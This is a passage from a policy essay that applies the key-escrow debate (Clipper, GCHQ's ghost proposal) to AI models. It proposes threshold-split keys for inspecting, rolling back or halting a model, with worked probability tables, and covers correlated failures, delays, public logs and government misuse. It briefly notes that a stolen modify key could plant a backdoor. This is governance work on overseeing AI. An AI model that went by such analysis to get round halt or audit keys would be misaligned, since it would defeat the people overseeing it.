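Levy and Robinson (2018), two senior officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, made a more careful case in *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*. They rejected a global key held by governments as "catastrophically dumb". They wanted a person at the service provider to carry out each request, which would limit the number of requests. They also accepted that police cannot expect access every time, and called for expert review of any design and some form of public audit.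 In their view, users already trust providers with much, including the keys that sign software updates, and exceptional access should not fundamentally change that trust.

Their example was a provider that silently adds a police officer to an encrypted chat. The encryption stays intact, but the provider has to stop the suspect's phone from announcing the new member. *Open Letter to GCHQ on the Threats Posed by the Ghost Proposal* (Franklin and Thompson, 2019) introduced a critical reply with 47 signatories. An app that hides a participant from its users seems to change how far they can trust it, so the example fits poorly with the principle. The British government nevertheless adopted the principles for its dealings with industry, according to *Written testimony of Chloe Squires, Director National Security, Home Office*.

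The opponents have also had to explain why police would not need the access. Blaze cites an official count of 3,194 American wiretaps in 2010. Investigators encountered encryption in six of them, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. Strong encryption has since become the default in popular messaging apps, so these figures are weak evidence about wiretaps today.

### Which premises hold for AI models

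The premise about forward secrecy mostly fails for model weights. A messaging service can delete a key once it has delivered the message, but a developer has to decrypt the same weights every time a server starts, so it must keep a working key anyway. The premise still holds for the claims people send to the insurer's model. A key that opened every past claim would expose the claimants' private lives, much as an escrow key for messages would.

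Complexity is a smaller problem than it was for phones. Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, and they run them in a limited number of data centres, so engineers could test an access feature thoroughly. They could also test it openly, because a regulator, unlike a police officer with a wiretap, doesn't need to hide an inspection from the company. Abelson and colleagues accept that key escrow works tolerably well within a single country and a well-regulated industry. They give the example of a bank that keeps the keys to its employees' laptops so that a fraud investigator can have a trader's laptop unlocked. The insurer's model is more like that laptop than like a messaging app used worldwide. However, a secure enclave already has many parts that can fail, and an access feature would add another.

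The premise about concentrated targets is stronger for AI than for phones. A thief with the key to the weights would also need a copy of the encrypted file, but the data-centre host has one and an intruder might get one. The thief would then have a working model, perhaps with dangerous abilities, rather than people's messages, and nobody could take the model back. Barr's reply does not apply here, because he limited it to consumer products. He excluded launch codes and large companies' specialised encryption, and the weights of a leading model belong with those exceptions.

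However, that premise depends partly on speed, and an AI audit is rarely urgent. An auditor who wants to know why a model rejects claims from one town can wait a few days while several people fetch their parts of a key from a safe. Halting a model may be urgent, but it does not require decrypting the weights. Police who want to listen to a call, by contrast, need to decrypt it immediately.

The dispute over jurisdiction remains, because if the insurer's model runs in three countries, all three governments may want a key. They can divide the power to halt the model by making each government's key work only on servers in its own territory. This wouldn't work for the power to read the weights, which are the same everywhere, so a leak by the least careful government could expose the weights used in all three countries.

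Critics of the Clipper chip asked why criminals would use encryption that the government could read. The same objection applies to escrow for AI models, because someone who steals a model, or downloads one with open weights, will not deposit a key. Escrow can only help with companies a regulator can already identify, and the regulator can usually just order those companies to act. Holding its own key helps the regulator most when the developer refuses, has gone out of business, or has lost control of its systems to an intruder.

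### A separate key for each power

The Clipper chip's escrow keys had a single purpose, which was to read calls. An overseer of an AI model may need to inspect, modify or halt it, and could have a different key for each. None of the three has to decrypt the weights for the person who holds it:

| Power | What the key lets an overseer do | What a thief could do with it | What it must not allow |
|---|---|---|---|
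| Inspect | Start an audit program that is already on the key server's approved list | Run the program and read its results | Approving a new program |
| Modify | Return the model to an earlier version that the developer signed | Bring back a version with a known fault | Signing new weights |
| Halt | Stop the model from answering | Cut off the insurer's service | Restarting it, or reading weights or claims |

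The limits in the last column matter most for inspection. An unrestricted inspection key would be nearly as dangerous as the decryption key, because its holder could approve a program that copied out the weights. As with enclave audits, an independent reviewer could approve new tools.

The power to modify the model should be the most restricted. An overseer who could sign new weights could plant a backdoor, and so could anyone who stole the key. Abelson and colleagues describe a related problem with encrypted messages, where in the most common modern schemes the key that decrypts a message can also forge one. A developer avoids this by signing the weights with a key kept separate from the encryption key, so that someone who can read the model cannot pass off an altered copy as genuine.

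These distinctions depend on the software in the enclave, which checks who signed each order and what the signer's key permits. Someone who compromised the enclave could ignore all of them.

### Three holders out of five

Requiring several bodies to act together protects against a theft from any one of them. The usual method of splitting a key, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides it in a curve. Suppose the key is the number 7. Someone picks a random curve that has the height 7 at *x* = 0, such as *y* = 7 + 2*x* + *x*<sup>2</sup>. They then give each of five holders one point on it:

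| Holder (*x*) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share (*y*) | 10 | 15 | 22 | 31 | 42 |

Only one curve of this type passes through any three points, so three holders can work out the curve and read off the 7. Two holders learn nothing, because for every possible key there is a curve that passes through both their points. (Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around like a clock.)

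When the key is put back together, one machine briefly holds all of it. Newer methods avoid this by having each holder sign an order with their own share. These partial signatures combine into one valid signature without the complete key ever being in one place. These methods suit an order to halt because it needs only a signature.

Suppose the five holders for the insurer's model are the insurance regulator, a court, an audit institute, the developer and a foreign regulator. In a given year, an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each of them, independently of the others. The attacker needs at least three. There are ten ways to choose three holders out of five, five ways to choose four, and one way to choose all five, so the chance is

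10 × 0.05<sup>3</sup> × 0.95<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.05<sup>4</sup> × 0.95 + 0.05<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12%.

Now suppose that each holder has a 10% chance of being unreachable when a lawful order arrives. The order fails if three or more are unreachable. The same calculation with 0.1 and 0.9 gives about 0.0086, or 0.86%. Both results are far better than for a single holder, and changing the number of holders required improves one at the expense of the other:

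| Holders required | Attacker gains control | Lawful order fails |
|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 5% | 10% |
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

The "1 of 5" row shows what would happen if five governments each insisted on a complete key. Clipper needed both of its agencies. With these figures, that arrangement would have given an attacker a 0.25% chance of success and would have failed 19% of the time.

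The number of keys required should depend on the power they unlock. An inspection can wait a few days, so four of five would be reasonable. A halt may not be able to wait, and a stolen halt key does less lasting harm, so two of five might be better. The insurer and the host should still be able to stop the model by themselves.

It also matters whether the holders must act to stop the model or to keep it running. If three of five must sign a stop order, the 0.86% is the chance that the order fails. If three of five must instead renew a daily lease, it is the chance each day of an unplanned stop, which would mean about three a year.

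### When the holders fail together

The calculation assumes that the holders fail independently. But all five might keep their shares in the same model of secure device, and a flaw in that device would expose every share.

If one percentage point of each holder's 5% chance of compromise comes from a shared flaw that exposes all five at once, the attacker's overall chance rises roughly ninefold, from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared flaw, so adding more holders with the same device would barely help. If every compromise came from a shared cause, the attacker's chance would be 5%, the same as with a single holder.

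Shared failures also reduce availability. If two percentage points of each keyholder's 10% chance of being unavailable come from a shared event, such as a network failure that cuts off everyone, a lawful order fails about 2.5% of the time instead of 0.86%.

Shared failures are common enough to plan for. Nextgov reported that the Salt Typhoon campaign hit around 80 telephone and internet companies in several countries, and that the hackers often targeted features of equipment from the same manufacturer, Cisco.

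Holders can reduce the risk by using devices from different makers and by not sharing staff or software suppliers. They also need to be under different legal jurisdictions. If four of the five holders in the example were in the same country, its government could pass a law ordering all four to sign, and the scheme would protect against that government no better than a single key.

### Delays and public logs

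A delay gives people time to notice misuse. After receiving a valid inspection order, the key server could immediately tell all five holders and the developer, then wait 72 hours before starting the audit program. Any of them could raise the alarm if the order was forged, and the developer could go to court if it was genuine but unlawful. Orders to halt should take effect at once, with a quick review afterwards. Like a time-based key lease, a delay needs a clock that the host cannot change.

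A public log that nobody can alter unnoticed would make secret use of the keys harder, because the enclave could refuse any order missing from it. Apple users' devices similarly refuse software that is missing from Apple's log. In Greece, the illegal wiretaps ran for ten months on a system without proper auditing, and many of the systems that Salt Typhoon breached also kept poor records. A regulator that didn't want to announce an investigation in advance could publish a hash of the order first and the order itself later. The hash would prove that the order existed on that date without revealing what it said.

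Both measures work better for some powers than for others. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that hardware for overseeing AI should aim to reveal tampering reliably, as international nuclear inspections do, because nobody can make it tamper-proof. This is a sensible standard for a halt key, because holders who discover a theft can replace the key and restart the model. For a key that decrypts the weights, evidence of theft comes too late, since the thief may already have the model.

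### Who has proposed such keys, and who might misuse them

Most proposals for AI would give overseers control over computing power, not a copy of a model's decryption key. Ansari describes Ramiah and colleagues' proposal for a "Global Compute Pause Button", which would combine chip registers, offline licences and limits on the number of calculations. Belfield proposes an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with a separate agreement on secure chips. Ansari warns that many of the mechanisms these plans rely on do not exist yet. Petrie's chip licences and FlexHEG, which could require several parties' approval, come close to the three-of-five scheme.

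The European Commission's right to request a model's weights is the closest existing law comes to privileged access. The developer still holds the keys and has to cooperate, so this is not escrow. The American kill-switch bill also acts through the companies and leaves the keys with them.

Public support for stronger powers seems to be growing. Frazier and Klaassen cite a September 2026 poll in which half of American adults wanted AI development paused. But a government that held its own keys could use them for purposes the public never agreed to. The Electronic Frontier Foundation called the Clipper scheme "key surrender" for this reason. Officials with a halt key could threaten a company that had criticised them. A full decryption key would let a government copy a model for its military or police. The power to modify may be the most worrying, because a government could make the insurer's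 model harsher on its opponents and the claimants would have no way to tell.

A company that receives an order can object or tell the public, but a government with a complete key needs nobody's help. Levy and Robinson wanted a person at the provider to carry out every request, partly to limit the scale of use. For AI, that would let the developer block its own inspection. Splitting the keys is a better compromise if no government controls enough holders to act alone. In the three-of-five example, at least three holders would have to be outside any one government's reach, so a second foreign regulator would have to replace one of the domestic bodies, and the developer would have to be based abroad. Few governments are likely to accept this for the power to halt a model in an emergency, though they have less reason to refuse it for the power to read one.
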